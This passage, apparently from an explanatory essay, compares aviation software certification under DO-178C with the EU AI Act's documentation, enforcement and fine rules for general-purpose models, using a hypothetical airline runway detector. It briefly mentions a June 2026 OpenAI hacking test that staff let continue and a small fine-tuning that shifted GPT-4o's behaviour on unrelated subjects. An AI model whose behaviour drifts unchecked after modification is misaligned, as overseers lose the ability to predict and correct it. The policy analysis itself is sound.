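
1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The airline could reduce this risk by using more notices in each test or by accepting fewer updates.

### What European law requires developers to record

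The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents. The fuller set, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand, covers the model's design, training process, data, computing power, energy use and test results. The shorter set, for companies that build on the model, covers the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, how to integrate the model, and the type and origin of the training data. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Most open-source models, except the most powerful ones, are exempt from the requirement to keep the two sets.

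A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. Its signatories promise to keep each model's documentation for ten years and to answer requests from companies that build on the model, normally within 14 days. Developers of the most powerful models also write a safety framework that sets out who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities they have to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A named risk owner could have mattered at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff advised that the hacking test didn't need to stop, because it would at least have been clear whose decision that was.

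| Item | Aviation software file | EU documents for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Use | One function on a particular aircraft | Intended tasks and acceptable uses |
| Requirements | Numbered and linked to code and tests | Description of the design, with no required links |
| Data | For learned parts, EASA wants every image traceable to its source | Type, origin and selection of data |
| Tests | Each linked to a requirement | Results and methods, but no complete set of requirements to link them to |
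| Versions | A part number for every approved version | Up-to-date documents, with old ones kept under the code |
| Changes | The applicant shows which evidence still holds | Developers update the documents; no general approval of each change |
| Customers | Receive an approved product and its limits | Receive the shorter set of documents |
| Approval | Before passengers fly | Not needed before release |

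Aviation companies don't hand over everything either. DO-178C requires them to submit only a plan, an index of the software's configuration and a summary of the work, and to keep the rest available for inspection. The European documents may be just as long. The main difference is that they describe a model, while an aviation file is meant to show that a product meets its requirements.

The biggest gap for the airline is that the Act doesn't list the test results among the items required in the shorter set. That set has to give companies a good understanding of the model's abilities and limits, but the airline would learn only roughly what kind of text the model was trained on, and not whether the supplier had ever tested it on airport notices.

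The rules also tie responsibility for changes to computing power, which is awkward because small modifications can have broad effects. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A modification that used far less changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

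The documentation duties began to apply in August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

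The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The office has opened a complaint channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Gao writes that they can use it if a supplier's technical documents are inadequate, so the airline could file a complaint there. National authorities will supervise many of the high-risk systems that companies build on these models, but national enforcement is behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact for market surveillance was, although the deadline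 had been August 2025.

### Who can afford the records

Heavy documentation can favour large companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. A €2 million safety file would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns €20 billion a year, and 20% for one that earns €10 million. Maximum fines have a similar effect. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which could be more than a small developer earns in a year. Regulators can impose less, but a small company may still decide not to take the risk.

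Requiring more from suppliers would be better than exempting small companies entirely, since the runway detector is equally dangerous whoever makes it. If 200 small companies build on the same model and each spends €50,000 looking for the same weakness, they spend €10 million in total. The supplier could look once and share the result. Each company would still have to test its own use, but it could start from the supplier's findings.

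The other worry is delay, as in the Big Freeze. Suppose airlines using the runway detector make 50,000 landings a month, one in 10,000 of them is on a wet runway in low sun, and the detector misses one in five of those runways. The detector would then miss one runway for each month of delay.

A rushed update can cost more. If it has a one-in-ten chance of introducing a new fault that affects one landing in 1,000, the expected number of failures in the first month is:

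50,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 5

With these numbers, a three-month review is worth the wait. It would not be if the old fault were more common or if engineers could quickly reverse the update.

Regulators can avoid much of this conflict by treating restrictions differently from other changes. On the same day, the airline could stop using the detector on wet runways in low sun, or a chatbot's developer could switch off a dangerous tool, without waiting for the evidence that a retrained model needs. Airlines did much the same with the A320. A restriction can create new hazards, for instance if crews have come to depend on the detector, so the company should still check the fallback first. But that check is usually much smaller than a full reassessment, and the restriction gives the company time to test the permanent repair properly.
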